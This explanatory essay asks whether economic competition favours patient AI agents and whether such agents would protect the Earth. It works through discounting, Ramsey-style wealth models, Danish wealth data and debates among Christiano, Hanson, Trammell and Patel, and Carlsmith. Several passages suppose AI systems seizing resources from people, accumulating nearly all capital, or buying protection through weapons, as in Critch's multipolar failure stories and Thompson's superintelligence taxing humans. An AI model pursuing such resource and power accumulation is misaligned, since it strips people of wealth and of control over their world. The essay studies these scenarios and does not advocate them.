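# Does competition favour patient AI agents, and would patient AI agents look after the Earth?

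## What does it mean for an AI agent to be patient, and why might that matter for the Earth?

In economics, patience means giving benefits in the distant future nearly the same weight as benefits now. An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. If businesses hand more and more of their decisions to AI agents, competition among the agents may in the long run leave most resources with those that care most about the distant future.

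That prospect matters for the Earth because a forest, a fishery or a mild climate can yield benefits for centuries, while felling, overfishing and burning coal bring gains this year. Patient owners who mean to go on using the planet may therefore have a reason not to wreck it. Whether they would preserve it depends on where their patience comes from and what they want from the planet.

### Discount rates and what goes into them

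An agent's discount rate is the yearly rate at which it marks down the value of later benefits. A patient agent has a low discount rate. The markdown compounds, so a benefit B that arrives in t years is worth B/(1 + r)^t today, where r is the discount rate. Over a century, a modest difference in r therefore makes a very large difference to what the benefit is worth today.

| Discount rate per year | Value today of 100 due in 10 years | Due in 30 years | Due in 100 years |
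|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.5 | 74.2 | 37 |
| 5% | 61.4 | 23.1 | 0.76 |
| 20% | 16.2 | 0.42 | about a millionth |

At 20 percent, an agent would pay roughly one cent today to avert a loss of a million dollars a hundred years from now.

*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) compares how biology, economics and machine learning treat delay, and traces discounting, or valuing future rewards less than present ones, to three sources. First, an agent may simply dislike waiting. Economists call this pure time preference, the part of the discount rate that reflects delay alone, apart from risk or expected growth. Second, the agent may doubt that it will be around to collect the reward. This doubt depends on the hazard rate, which is the yearly chance that the agent dies, is replaced or loses its property before the benefit arrives. Third, the agent may measure the reward against a standard that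 changes over time, as happens with economic growth.

An agent may discount the future because it dislikes waiting (pure time preference) or because it may not survive (hazard), and the two can produce the same behaviour. Suppose an agent has no pure time preference but faces a 5 percent chance of deletion every year. Its chance of lasting a century is about 0.6 percent, so it values a personal benefit of 100 a century from now at about 0.6. An agent that is safe from deletion but has a 5 percent annual dislike of waiting would value it at about the same. A secure backup would make the first agent patient but would not change the second. However, an agent that wants a forest to be standing in a hundred years, whether or not it is there to see it, need not discount for its own deletion, except to the extent that nobody else would protect the forest.

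Governments have to put numbers on these parts. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the British government's guidance for appraising public projects, uses a rate of 3.5 percent for the first thirty years, made up of 0.5 for pure time preference, 1.0 for the risk of catastrophe and 2.0 for growth. The growth part reflects the fact that richer people get less wellbeing from an extra pound. It equals the expected growth of consumption (2 percent) multiplied by the elasticity of marginal utility, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which the Treasury sets at 1.0. The growth part need not apply to machines. An agent that values the billionth unit of whatever it wants as much as the first has an elasticity of zero, so the growth part of its discount rate is also zero. With the Treasury's other figures unchanged, the rate would fall to 1.5 percent, and 100 due in a century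 would be worth about 23 today, compared with about 3 at a flat 3.5 percent.

The market interest rate, by contrast, is the yearly return that anyone can earn by investing. It depends on the economy as a whole and hardly at all on one owner's attitude to waiting. Freeman and Groom (2026) distinguish the two in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, which the Treasury commissioned. They write that a government can derive its discount rate from society's preferences over time or from the returns available to private investors. For the second approach, they point to inflation-adjusted yields on British government bonds, which were about 2 percent in June 2026.

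Tannira and Bettencourt derive the rule that an agent should wait while a reward grows faster than the discount rate and act once the two are equal. For an owner who can sell an asset and reinvest the proceeds, the relevant rate is the market return, however patient the owner is. Suppose a woodland worth 100 gains 2 percent a year in value while other investments return 5 percent. After a century the woodland is worth about 724, but the proceeds from selling it for timber today, if reinvested, would be worth about 13,150. An owner who wants only wealth therefore sells at once, even if they value the next century as much as today.

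### Patience in a machine

In reinforcement learning, where an AI system learns by trial and error from rewards, designers choose a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the agent weights a reward j steps away by γ^j. Tannira and Bettencourt remark that the field mostly picks this number for computational convenience. The discount applies per step, and a step may be very different from a year. With γ = 0.99 and one step a second, a reward ten minutes away keeps about a quarter of one percent of its weight, so an agent whose discount factor seems patient may be very short-sighted in real time.

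A patient agent will give up more to learn whether an untried option is better. Tannira and Bettencourt analyse a choice between a safe payoff every turn and an untried option that pays either 1 every turn or nothing, where a single try reveals which. Suppose the untried option has a one in ten chance of being good. By their formula, an agent with γ = 0 tries it only if the safe payoff is below 0.1. An agent with γ = 0.99 will give up a safe payoff of as much as 0.92 to find out, because it can use what it learns on every later turn.

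If a system doesn't plan with an explicit discount factor, an observer has to infer its patience from its choices. This is difficult because, as Tannira and Bettencourt show, an agent that expects rewards to grow slowly behaves just like one that discounts steeply. For example, an agent that cuts down a forest may care little about the future, or it may care a great deal but expect forests to yield little.

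### Many firms and no takeover

The hopeful argument concerns a setting in which many AI firms (businesses in which AI agents make the decisions) buy, sell and invest alongside one another and none of them takes over. Discussions of dangerous AI often centre instead on one system that seizes control. AI firms harm the Earth as a by-product of production, which requires no ill will towards anything living there. A firm that needs copper digs up a hillside, and a firm that needs cooling water drains a lake. Economists call it conversion when an owner turns land, water or living stock to another use, such as a mine, a power plant or a data centre.

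The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells stories with this structure in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In these stories, competitive pressure to produce leads to human extinction, although no single human or automated agency causes it. Competition among today's AI companies doesn't seem to encourage patience either. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, describes an industry in which competition typically leads companies to put growth and rapid returns first and encourages them to deploy systems before they fully understand the environmental risks. So the hopeful argument has to be about a longer run, in which competition matters more for its effect on who owns what than for its effect on this year's decisions.

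### The hopeful argument

1. Competition selects for patience. Agents that give more weight to the distant future save and reinvest more, so over time they own or run more of the economy.
2. Patient agents conserve. An agent that cares about the distant future will not destroy the natural systems on which that future depends.

Selection here means the process by which types of agent that accumulate resources or copy themselves faster come to make up more of the whole. The first step holds only if agents differ in patience and those differences survive copying, retraining and changes of ownership. Patience must also lead to faster growth, and patient agents must be able to keep what they gather, because they gain no lasting advantage from savings that others seize.

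For a patient agent to look after the Earth, it must also either gain enough from keeping nature to beat the market interest rate or value nature for some other reason. A discount rate only multiplies a benefit. If a wetland does nothing for an agent and the agent does not care about it, the wetland's future is worth nothing to that agent even at a discount rate of zero.

### Who argues that patience wins

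The best-known statement of the first step comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *Why might the future be good?* (Christiano, 2013) argues that "What natural selection selects for is patience", not ruthless self-interest as is commonly thought. Christiano's reasoning is that almost any goal gives its holder a reason to survive and gather resources. Somebody who wants a universe full of happy people has as much reason to expand as somebody who wants a universe full of copies of himself. He concludes that winners differ from losers in how much they care about later outcomes.

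He gives three examples. In finance, patient investors earn more and eventually accumulate much of the wealth. In economists' formal version of this, the most patient owner ends up with all the capital under strict conditions. In demography, people who care about the future may have more children to influence it. In government, people who care about politics in a hundred years will use their influence for that and give up victories today.

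*Why might the future be good?* gives two reasons why history has not looked like this already. Animals, including humans, mostly do not reason backwards from distant goals. And parents pass on their values very imperfectly, so each generation starts with a fresh set. Machines might remove both obstacles if their makers could fix the values of the next generation directly. AI is therefore central to the argument, but it is also the least certain part. A commenter objected that Christiano was assuming people would soon build such stable systems and give them altruistic values, and that these systems would compete successfully with cruder rivals. Christiano conceded that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence, and said he was more than 50 percent but less than 90 percent confident that people would manage it.

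Christiano thinks that preferences about one's own near-term comfort should fade, and that what people want for the far future is mostly altruistic. He doesn't discuss forests or fisheries. *Should we expect the future to be good?*, a reply to Christiano, challenges the step from patience to good values. It models groups whose share of the population grows when they spread faster than average. Far-sighted altruists who start at 1 percent and spread 50 percent faster than short-sighted people reach about 10 percent in five years and 60 percent in ten. But if the model also includes equally far-sighted fanatics, who start at 0.2 percent and spread faster still, the altruists peak at just over 20 percent and then decline. The growth rates are invented, and the reply itself calls it rather implausible that fanatics would keep such a lead. But the objection doesn't depend on the numbers, because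 two agents can both give the year 3000 full weight and want opposite things from it, such as a living ocean or an ocean full of cooling pipes.

The economist Robin Hanson also predicts that patience will win out. In *Long Views Are Coming*, he argues that competition will keep favouring units, such as firms, cities or nations, that can plan over long periods, until they dominate. He welcomes this because the future will no longer be neglected, but it gives him pause that some of these units may have preferences that differ from those of living humans. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper about dormant alien civilizations, reaches a related view for different reasons. It argues that a safe civilization has one less reason to discount the future, and that projects such as interstellar travel may weed out impatient civilizations, so that only those with low discount rates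 act on the largest scales.

Hanson's *Long Views Are Competitive* argues that the further ahead decision-makers look, the more they must consider what they have to accommodate, and the less they can consider what they want. Someone who cares only about the next 24 hours can make art and skip work, but someone who cares about the next decade has to eat, earn and keep friends. Similarly, a firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably last the year but probably not the next few decades. People who care about the long run should therefore focus more than others on their competitors, and Hanson thinks most self-described long-term thinkers do not.

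This is awkward for the Earth because it sets the two steps against each other. Suppose two AI firms of equal size each earn 5 percent a year. If one reinvests everything and the other spends a fifth of its earnings on sparing wetlands, the second grows at 4 percent and after a century is only 38 percent of the first's size. Christiano's reasoning suggests that a patient agent can avoid falling behind by competing as hard as everyone else now and spending on its values later. That may work for altruism towards future people, but it works badly for nature, because money earned by draining a marsh can't bring back a species that lived only there. Hanson himself, in his essay *Nature Is Doomed*, expects the worst for wild nature.

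### Conservation for use and environmental care

Conservation for use means keeping a natural resource because doing so is profitable. Environmental care means keeping nature for its own sake, or for the people and animals that depend on it, even at a cost. A water company that protects a forest because the trees filter its water is practising conservation for use, and it will stop when a filtration plant becomes cheaper. Most of the available arguments that patient AI agents would look after the Earth support only conservation for use, though hopeful readers tend to take the claim as a promise of environmental care.

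The closest published version of that step is in Thompson (2025), *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, which considers a single all-powerful AI with no concern for human welfare. The AI can seize a large amount S now and a small amount s in every later year, because people with nothing left stop producing. Or it can take a moderate amount T every year, as a tax. It does better with the tax when its yearly discount factor is at least (S − T)/(S − s). If S is 100, s is 10 and T is 30, any discount rate below about 29 percent is patient enough. But if the tax brings in only 12, the rate must be below about 2.3 percent. The less extra the AI gets each year by leaving people able to produce, the more patient it must be to choose the tax.

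Thompson expects such an AI to be patient because a digital system can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. He adds in a footnote that a sufficiently patient AI would choose a sustainable level of pollution. This is purely conservation for use, and it depends on the AI's monopoly, because a sole ruler bears the whole loss when the land it taxes is degraded. If a thousand firms share a river basin and each bears a thousandth of the damage it does, a firm with a discount rate of zero may still find it profitable to pollute. Thompson also considers rival AIs, but in that case plunder is limited by people's ability to move to a less greedy AI, which doesn't protect rivers and forests.

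James Lovelock, who originated the Gaia hypothesis that living things help keep the Earth habitable, made a similar argument based on climate. In Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), he wrote that electronic beings would have to live on a planet under a warming sun, so "initially at least" they would need the organic world to keep it cool. In an interview, Science Focus' *James Lovelock*, he said they would be acting in their own interests. That motive would last only as long as they needed the organic world. According to Discover's *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth’s Future*, he thought the machines might first help protect the planet and later remake it to suit synthetic life.

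*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that when AIs compete for human help, they bid up its price until humans receive the whole value of their cooperation. But that value falls to zero as the AIs cease to depend on humans, however many AIs there are, because competition sets the price of what humans supply and cannot create demand for it. The argument carries over fairly directly to nature, since pollinating insects and clean rivers would also lose their value to AI firms once the firms had substitutes for them.

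Care would not lapse in that way, but according to the same paper, AIs that all care about humans to some degree would each prefer another to give, because one AI's gift benefits every other AI that cares. If care for nature works similarly, several AI firms could all be patient and want a forest to stand, yet together spend too little to save it.

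## Why would the most patient owner end up with almost everything?

Frank Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) contains a formal version of Christiano's claim that patient investors accumulate much of the wealth. Ramsey imagined families that live for ever and differ in how steeply they discount the future. Families whose discount rate is below the market interest rate gain by waiting, so they save, and their spending rises year after year. Those whose discount rate is above it spend first, use up their capital and then borrow as much as lenders will allow. Ramsey assumed that beyond some income nobody could become any happier, a state he called bliss, and that below some much lower income nobody could stay alive. Families' incomes stop rising at the first level and stop falling at the second. He conjectured that society would settle into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss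 and the improvident at the subsistence level".

The conjecture depends on families that last. Ramsey also considered people who care nothing for their heirs. They start work without capital, save while they are young if the interest rate makes it worthwhile, and spend everything before they die. The impatient are then in debt on average, but no class ends up with all the capital, because nobody leaves wealth to the next generation. An AI firm with no natural lifespan would be more like the families than like these people.

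### Why the interest rate falls to the most patient household's rate

Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, confirmed Ramsey's conjecture in a full model of an economy. Households live for ever, earn wages, own capital and may not borrow. They can start with different amounts of capital, but their discount rates determine the outcome. The model has a single steady state, in which the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages.

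Suppose three households have discount rates of 1, 3 and 5 percent, and capital earns 6 percent a year after wear and tear. All three have a reason to save. As they save, the return falls, because the more machines each worker has, the less another machine adds. Once the return is below 5 percent, the household with the 5 percent rate would rather spend, so it starts selling its capital. The household with the 3 percent rate does the same once the return is below 3 percent. The most patient household keeps saving until the return reaches 1 percent.

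The return settles at 1 percent, the discount rate of the most patient household. If it were higher, that household would go on saving. If it were lower, all three would eat into their capital, machines would become scarce and the return would rise again. At 1 percent, the other two households want to spend more than they earn, so they sell capital until they have none left. Since they can't borrow, they live on their wages from then on. Hayashi (2019), in *Investment in time preference and long-run distribution*, explains the same result in another way: a household's wealth can hold steady only if its discount rate equals the interest rate, and one interest rate can't equal several different discount rates.

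A lower interest rate can also protect nature. If a very patient owner saved enough to push the market return down to 1 percent, even an owner who wanted only wealth would keep the woodland from the previous section, because it gained 2 percent a year.

A household that owns all the capital still doesn't own everything, because the others earn wages. Suppose a hundred households do equal work, capital earns a third of all output, and machines lose 5 percent of their value a year. If the most patient household has a discount rate of 1 percent, it ends up with every machine, but it consumes only about nine times as much as each of the others, because most of what the machines earn goes on replacing them. The other ninety-nine still account for over 90 percent of all consumption. But in 1982 the economist Truman Bewley proved that without the ban on borrowing, when households can also pledge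 their future wages, all but the most patient consume nothing after some finite time.

### What Mitra and Sorger proved

Becker's result describes an economy at rest and leaves open whether an economy that starts elsewhere would reach that state. Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved in *On Ramsey's conjecture* that, in their version of the model, every possible path leads there. After some finite time, the most patient household owns the entire capital stock and never loses it, even if it began with no capital and had to save out of its wages.

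Mitra and Sorger need many assumptions. The number of households is fixed, and each lives for ever with a constant discount rate. One household is strictly more patient than the others. Every household foresees future wages and interest rates perfectly, and none is large enough to influence them. The economy makes a single good, which households can either eat or turn into capital, and capital has diminishing returns. There are no taxes, thefts or accidents.

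The result also requires time to run continuously. If households decide once per period, impatient households can repeatedly regain capital, and the economy can cycle or behave chaotically. Mitra and Sorger therefore warn against intuitive explanations that ignore how a model treats time, and the story of the three households above is one. The most patient household owns everything after a finite time, but their theorem doesn't establish whether that is fifty years or fifty thousand.

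### How long it takes

A simpler case gives an idea of how fast the more patient owner pulls ahead. Two investors live entirely off their wealth and earn the same return. Both have logarithmic utility, meaning a 10 percent rise in spending is worth the same to them whether they are rich or poor. Such an investor spends a share of its wealth each year equal to its discount rate. If the return is 5 percent, the wealth of an investor with a discount rate of 1 percent grows by 4 percent a year, and the wealth of one with a discount rate of 3 percent grows by 2 percent. The ratio of the first fortune to the second therefore grows by about 2 percent a year.

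Suppose the patient investor starts with 1 percent of all wealth and its only rival has the other 99 percent. If the patient investor's wealth grows 2 percentage points a year faster, compounded continuously, it catches up after ln(99)/0.02 years, or about 230. After another 230 years, it has 99 percent of all wealth. The table shows how the timing depends on the gap between the two discount rates.

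| Gap between discount rates | Years until the patient investor holds half | Years until it holds 99 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 919 | 1,838 |
| 2 points | 230 | 460 |
| 10 points | 46 | 92 |

A higher return does not bring the takeover any closer, because it raises the growth rate of both fortunes equally. If AI raised the return from 5 to 50 percent, the two fortunes would grow at 49 and 47 percent, and the patient investor would still need 230 years to reach half.

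In this example, the return stays at 5 percent however much capital the two investors accumulate. Even the impatient investor is therefore about ten thousand times richer after 460 years than at the start, although it then owns only 1 percent of the total. In Becker's model, it would have nothing left, because the return falls below its discount rate.

The timing depends on how quickly extra spending loses its value. Logarithmic utility corresponds to the elasticity of 1.0 that the Treasury uses. If both investors had an elasticity of 2, the ratio would grow half as fast and all the times in the table would double.

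### Patience and accurate beliefs

In these models everyone knows the future. The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley extended the result to markets with uncertainty, where investors can bet on every possible outcome and disagree about the odds. They found that survival depends on patience and accurate beliefs together.

In the simple case of logarithmic utility, each investor spends its usual share of its wealth and spreads the rest over the possible outcomes in proportion to the odds it believes in. It gains on a rival whenever something happens that it thought more likely than the rival did. Wrong beliefs reduce the growth rate of its wealth by the average of ln(p/q), where p is the true probability of whatever happens and q is the probability the investor gave it. The investor for whom this average plus the discount rate is lowest ends up with nearly everything. Blume and Easley's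 result also covers other kinds of cautious investors, as long as they can trade on every outcome and the economy's total output stays within bounds.

Take two investors who bet once a year on a fair coin. One has a discount rate of 1 percent but believes that heads comes up 60 percent of the time. This mistake has the same effect on its share of wealth as adding about 2 percentage points to its discount rate, so it does no better than a rival who knows the odds and has a discount rate of 3 percent. If it believed that heads came up 65 percent of the time, the mistake would add 4.7 points, and it would eventually lose almost everything to the less patient rival. The yearly effect of a mistake grows with the number of bets, while the effect of impatience does not, so in a market that settles bets daily, a small error about the odds could outweigh a large advantage in patience. An AI firm that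 cares about the year 3000 may therefore own little by then if it forecasts badly.

### Patience and wealth in Denmark

The theory predicts that patient people should be richer than impatient people in similar circumstances. Epper, Fehr and colleagues (2020), in *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality*, tested this on 3,620 Danes, most of them in their thirties. In an online experiment in February 2015, each participant divided ten blocks of points, worth real money, between a payment in 8 weeks and one in 16 weeks. Postponed blocks earned interest, and participants made the choice at five interest rates. The researchers measured patience by the share of blocks each person postponed, and linked it to tax records of that person's wealth going back to 2001.

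Epper and colleagues found that the most patient third of people stood 6 to 7 percentiles higher in the wealth distribution of their age group than the least patient third, in every year from 2001 to 2015. Moving from the lowest patience score to the highest was associated with a rise of 11.4 percentiles and with 215,000 kroner more wealth, about half the median. Longer education and richer parents might explain part of this gap, but 8.5 of the 11.4 percentiles remained after they added 70 controls, including education, income, school grades and parents' wealth. Patient people therefore probably saved more than others with similar incomes and backgrounds.

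Still, patience on its own explains only about 1 percent of the variation in people's wealth rank, and having rich parents makes roughly twice as much difference. This counts against the theory less than it might seem to, because differences in patience have little time to build up within one lifetime. If two investors' discount rates differ by 2 percentage points, twenty years of saving would raise the patient investor's wealth relative to its rival's by only about 50 percent.

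Epper and colleagues found no significant link between patience and wealth among people with less than a month's income in cash and other liquid assets. This fits Becker's model, in which everyone who has run out of capital and can't borrow has the same wealth, however impatient they are.

Wealth might also make people patient. Epper and colleagues counter that, among 2,548 older Danes, answers to a survey question about waiting at ages 18 to 21 predicted wealth three decades later. Hayashi, however, analyses a model in which households can buy patience, for example through education. Those that begin with enough patience and capital buy more patience and get further ahead, while the others give up and decline. If this is right, society still splits into two classes, but who becomes patient depends partly on starting wealth.

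### Saving when machines do all the work

People without capital can live on wages, and can use them to start again. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, ask what happens when AI takes those wages away. They argue that until now the accumulation of capital has largely corrected itself, because extra capital earns less and pushes up wages. A worker with two hands, for example, has little use for a third hammer. But if robots can do every job, new robots don't need workers to operate them. Returns then hold up as capital grows, and the share of income that goes to owners, historically between 20 and 40 percent in rich countries, rises towards 100 percent.

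If everybody then saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks, inequality would stop growing but remain very high. Trammell and Patel suggest an income Gini coefficient of about 0.95, where 0 means everyone has the same income and 1 means one person has all of it. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63. But if some people persistently save more than others, the gap keeps widening. Someone who wastes a fortune today can go back to work, but in a fully automated economy a family that did so could hardly ever recover.

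This setting is close to the two-investor example, with no wages and a return that doesn't fall. It is worse for the woodland than Becker's, because Trammell and Patel expect interest rates many times higher than 5 percent.

They predict that the Earth will go to those who start out richest, are most patient, invest in the right way and can commit themselves and their heirs to carry on. The right way is roughly the Kelly rule, which sizes bets to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. The investors in the coin example also follow it. Trammell and Patel add that it is enough to act patient by saving a lot. An AI firm that reinvests everything because its founders' rules require it would grow as fast as one that does so because it cares about the distant future. Competition therefore favours owners who save a lot, for almost any reason.

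Starting wealth matters because large investors can often get higher returns, for instance by buying into private companies that aren't open to small savers. In the two-investor example, an extra 2 percentage points of return would let the impatient investor keep pace for ever. Commitment matters because heirs spend what they inherit. Trammell and Patel note that AI agents may find it much easier than people to bind themselves to a policy. Trammell and Patel also think a globally coordinated progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

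Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that Trammell and Patel have jumped to an extreme case. Unless machines are perfect substitutes for people in every task, labour's share of income can fall to zero only if capital grows without limit. The return on capital would then have to exceed depreciation plus whatever savers demand for waiting, for ever and however much capital there already was. Any shortage, such as of land, could end that growth. So could rapid progress, because it makes last year's machines obsolete. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, lose 30 percent of their value a year. If savers want another 3 to 5 percent for waiting, as Albrecht supposes, these chips must earn about 33 to 35 percent a year before anyone will buy more. He thinks capital's share of income might rise to 60 or 70 percent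 and stop there.

Albrecht's objection is strong against the prediction that wages will cease to matter, but it does much less to weaken the argument that competition favours patience. If the return on capital falls until saving stops, Becker's model applies again and the most patient household still ends up with all the capital, although in Albrecht's version everyone else keeps a wage.

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson also responded to the essay. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, he finds it contradictory to assume both that AI can do everything and that today's property law still holds. His objection also applies to the hopeful argument, which depends on savings being safe from seizure.

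A commenter on the essay accepts that capital will concentrate but expects AIs to own it. The commenter argues that in a rapid transition, new forms of capital appear faster than people can understand and invest in them, and that AIs will have better information. The human share of capital would then fall to roughly zero, however patient the human owners were, and only AIs would still be competing on patience.

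## When does the most patient owner fail to win?

Mitra and Sorger proved that the most patient household ends up with all the capital, but only under a long list of assumptions. Other economists have dropped some of these assumptions one at a time and found that less patient owners can then keep a share of the capital. In practice, an owner must also keep what it saves, and governments, rivals and heirs have often made that difficult.

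### How less patient owners keep some capital

Robert Becker's 1980 paper described an economy at rest. *On Ramsey Equilibrium* (2014), which he wrote with Ram Dubey and Tapan Mitra, shows that the ownership result can fail when households decide once per period and extra capital reduces the total that capital earns. Suppose 100 machines earn 10 each, or 1,000 in all, while 120 machines earn only 7 each, or 840. Wages can then swing from one period to the next, which gives even an impatient household a reason to save before a low-wage year. For example, a household with logarithmic utility might discount at 5 percent, earn 1 percent on savings and expect wages to alternate between 100 and 60. It would save about 18 in each high-wage year and spend it all in the next, so it would own capital every other year for ever.

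This exception probably matters little for AI firms. If machines can easily replace workers, adding machines raises the total income from capital, and the wage swings that gave the impatient household a reason to save need not arise.

Mitra and Sorger also assume a fixed number of households. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin (2025) assume instead that new households keep arriving with no wealth and that existing households take no account of them. The economy then settles into a state where either the most patient households own everything, as in Becker's model, or some less patient households hold capital too.

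The second pattern is possible because newcomers spread the capital stock over more people. To keep capital per head steady, existing owners must keep saving, which they will do only if the return stays above their discount rate. If the most patient households discount at 1 percent and the return settles at 2.5 percent, households that discount at 2 percent also gain by saving. Bouché and Pakhnin show that public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy for capital can each move an economy from the first pattern to the second. An AI economy would resemble this model if people kept launching new firms with their own goals and no capital, but not if existing firms owned all the copies they made.

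Lucas and Stokey (1984), in *Optimal growth with many consumers*, let households become less patient as they grow richer, instead of fixing each household's discount rate. Suppose the return is 5 percent. One household's discount rate starts at 1 percent and another's at 3 percent, and both rise by one percentage point for every million the household owns. Each household stops saving when its discount rate reaches 5 percent, the first at 4 million and the second at 2 million, and both keep what they have.

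Andolfatto and Redekop (1998), in *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth*, doubt that people behave like this. They see no tendency for wealthy people to accumulate less as they get richer. The Danish data, in which patient people were richer, don't suggest one either. An AI agent would behave like this only if it had a goal that it could largely satisfy, such as running one railway well.

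The ownership result also fails in Andolfatto and Redekop's model, where people face a constant chance of death each year and leave everything to an heir whose patience is drawn at random. A patient person who lives long enough retires on investment income, while an impatient one who lives long enough uses up the inheritance and lives on wages. Patient people are richer on average, but no family stays the richest forever, because its fortune eventually passes to someone who would rather spend it. An AI firm would face the same problem if each new model that took over its decisions had a different level of patience.

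*Time Preference and the Distributions of Wealth and Income* (Suen, 2012) describes further exceptions. One is progressive taxation. If capital earns 5 percent before tax, an owner who discounts at 1 percent stops saving when the tax on extra income reaches 80 percent, and one who discounts at 3 percent stops at 40 percent. Both can therefore hold capital, with the more patient owner in a higher tax bracket. Another exception is when owners are large enough to affect the interest rate. A giant firm may save less because more capital would lower the return on everything it already owns. The return then stays high enough for less patient owners to find saving worthwhile too.

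### Saving without patience

Suen makes an exception for owners who enjoy wealth for its own sake, from a capitalist spirit or for the status it brings. They get satisfaction from owning capital as well as interest on it, so they keep it even when the interest rate is below their discount rate.

With logarithmic utility and no growth, an owner in Suen's model is content with its wealth when

interest rate + a × (yearly spending ÷ wealth) = discount rate,

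where a measures how much the owner values wealth compared with spending. Suppose the interest rate is 1 percent and every owner also earns wages of 100 a year. The formula then gives the wealth at which each owner stops saving or selling.

| Discount rate | Taste for wealth (a) | Wealth the owner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.1 | 2,500 |
| 3% | 0.1 | 526 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 256 |
| 5% | 0.8 | 2,500 |

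Among owners that value wealth equally strongly, the more patient ones still hold more. But the last owner in the table, which discounts at 5 percent, holds as much as the most patient one because it values wealth eight times as strongly. An observer who saw only their accounts couldn't tell which of them cared about the distant future.

Outside pressure can have a similar effect. Andolfatto and Redekop use the term "artificial patience" for policies that make people act as if they were more patient, such as compulsory pension saving or lighter taxes on investment income. A worker whose employer pays a tenth of her wages into a pension builds up wealth even if she would rather spend the money.

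Selection rewards reinvestment whatever the motive, so an agent that wants only to grow may do better than one that cares about the year 3000. In the earlier example of two investors who both earned 5 percent, the one with a discount rate of 1 percent spent 1 percent of its wealth each year. An agent that wanted only to grow would spend nothing. If it started with 1 percent of all wealth, it would catch up with that patient investor after about 460 years. Only an investor with a discount rate of zero could grow as fast.

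### Carlsmith's locusts

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers an extreme version of such an agent in *Can goodness compete?*, a July 2025 talk. He starts from Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy whatever their rivals do until it is time to use what they have gathered.

Carlsmith's counterexample is a group of agents with "locust-like" values, who want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, they might burn most of it to travel 1 percent faster to the next. An agent that wanted the galaxy for something else, even making paperclips, couldn't copy that strategy without destroying most of what it wanted to use. On Earth, an AI firm that wants a living forest in the year 3000 has the same handicap against a rival that will burn the forest for power today.

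Carlsmith distinguishes this from an ordinary arms race because locusts don't want to stop, while the parties to an arms race would all prefer to stop and need only a credible agreement. He also lists more familiar handicaps, such as refusing to lie or steal, spending resources to keep one's values from drifting, and having to protect vulnerable humans. Caring for nature would be a handicap in the same way as protecting humans, because a rival can threaten a wetland that its protector can't move.

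One questioner asked whether failures of strategy-stealing favour bad values, since a bad agent may have scruples and weak points too. Carlsmith admitted that his argument is "a little cheat-sy", because he can pick the most dangerous opponent from all possible value systems, and real competition may never produce it. The objection is fair against the pure locust but weaker against milder cases. Many firms already pursue growth with little thought of what it is for, and Carlsmith thinks competition keeps pushing agents in that direction.

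A commenter on the talk put the chance that defence beats attack in space at about 80 percent, so leaving locusts alone would lose only about 20 percent of the future's value. The reasoning is that whoever reaches a distant place first can hold it with few resources. This is less reassuring on Earth, where firms are close together and share air and rivers, so a fence that stops a rival's bulldozers from entering a forest won't stop its smoke.

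Another questioner suggested that markets reward goodness, because firms compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve preferences in proportion to the money behind them. Wild animals have no money, so a market protects them only if someone with money cares about them or has a use for them.

Carlsmith thinks a world of locusts might be less bleak than it sounds. Its inhabitants would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, might well be conscious, and could be as varied as the species in an ecosystem. But he still favours limits on competition, because such a world could plausibly be very bad, despite the danger that whoever imposed the limits would become a tyrant.

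### Insecure property

In the basic models, owners keep whatever they save. Andolfatto and Redekop account for a constant yearly chance of death, d, by multiplying the discount factor by 1 − d. The same formula works for an owner that may lose its property, if the owner cares only about benefits it will receive itself.

A 5 percent yearly chance of seizure has the same effect as the 5 percent chance of deletion discussed earlier. An owner with no pure time preference gives next year's benefit a weight of 0.95, the same as a secure owner with a discount rate of about 5.3 percent. A perfectly patient owner of an insecure forest therefore has nearly the same reason to cut it down as an impatient owner of a secure one. A backup copy of the agent doesn't help, because the agent can lose the forest while it is still running.

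The most patient owner can still win if everybody faces the same risk. A 5 percent risk raises the effective discount rate of an owner who would otherwise discount at 1 percent to about 6.3 percent, and that of an owner who would otherwise discount at 3 percent to about 8.4 percent. Both save less, but the gap between them remains. The outcome changes if the risk falls mainly on those who have saved the most, which it may, because large fortunes are more likely to be stolen or taxed. A yearly risk of 2 percent that fell only on the patient owner would raise its effective rate from 1 percent to about 3.1 percent, and a secure rival with a discount rate of 3 percent would no longer fall behind.

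Patient owners also have the most to gain from better security. To a perfectly patient owner, an income of 1 a year for ever is worth 19 if the yearly risk of losing it is 5 percent, and 99 if the risk falls to 1 percent. For an owner with a discount rate of 20 percent, the same improvement raises the value only from 3.8 to 4.7. The patient owner would therefore pay up to 80 for the protection, and the impatient owner less than 1. Patient AI firms might buy a lot of protection, through courts and insurance or through weapons.

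### An early victory

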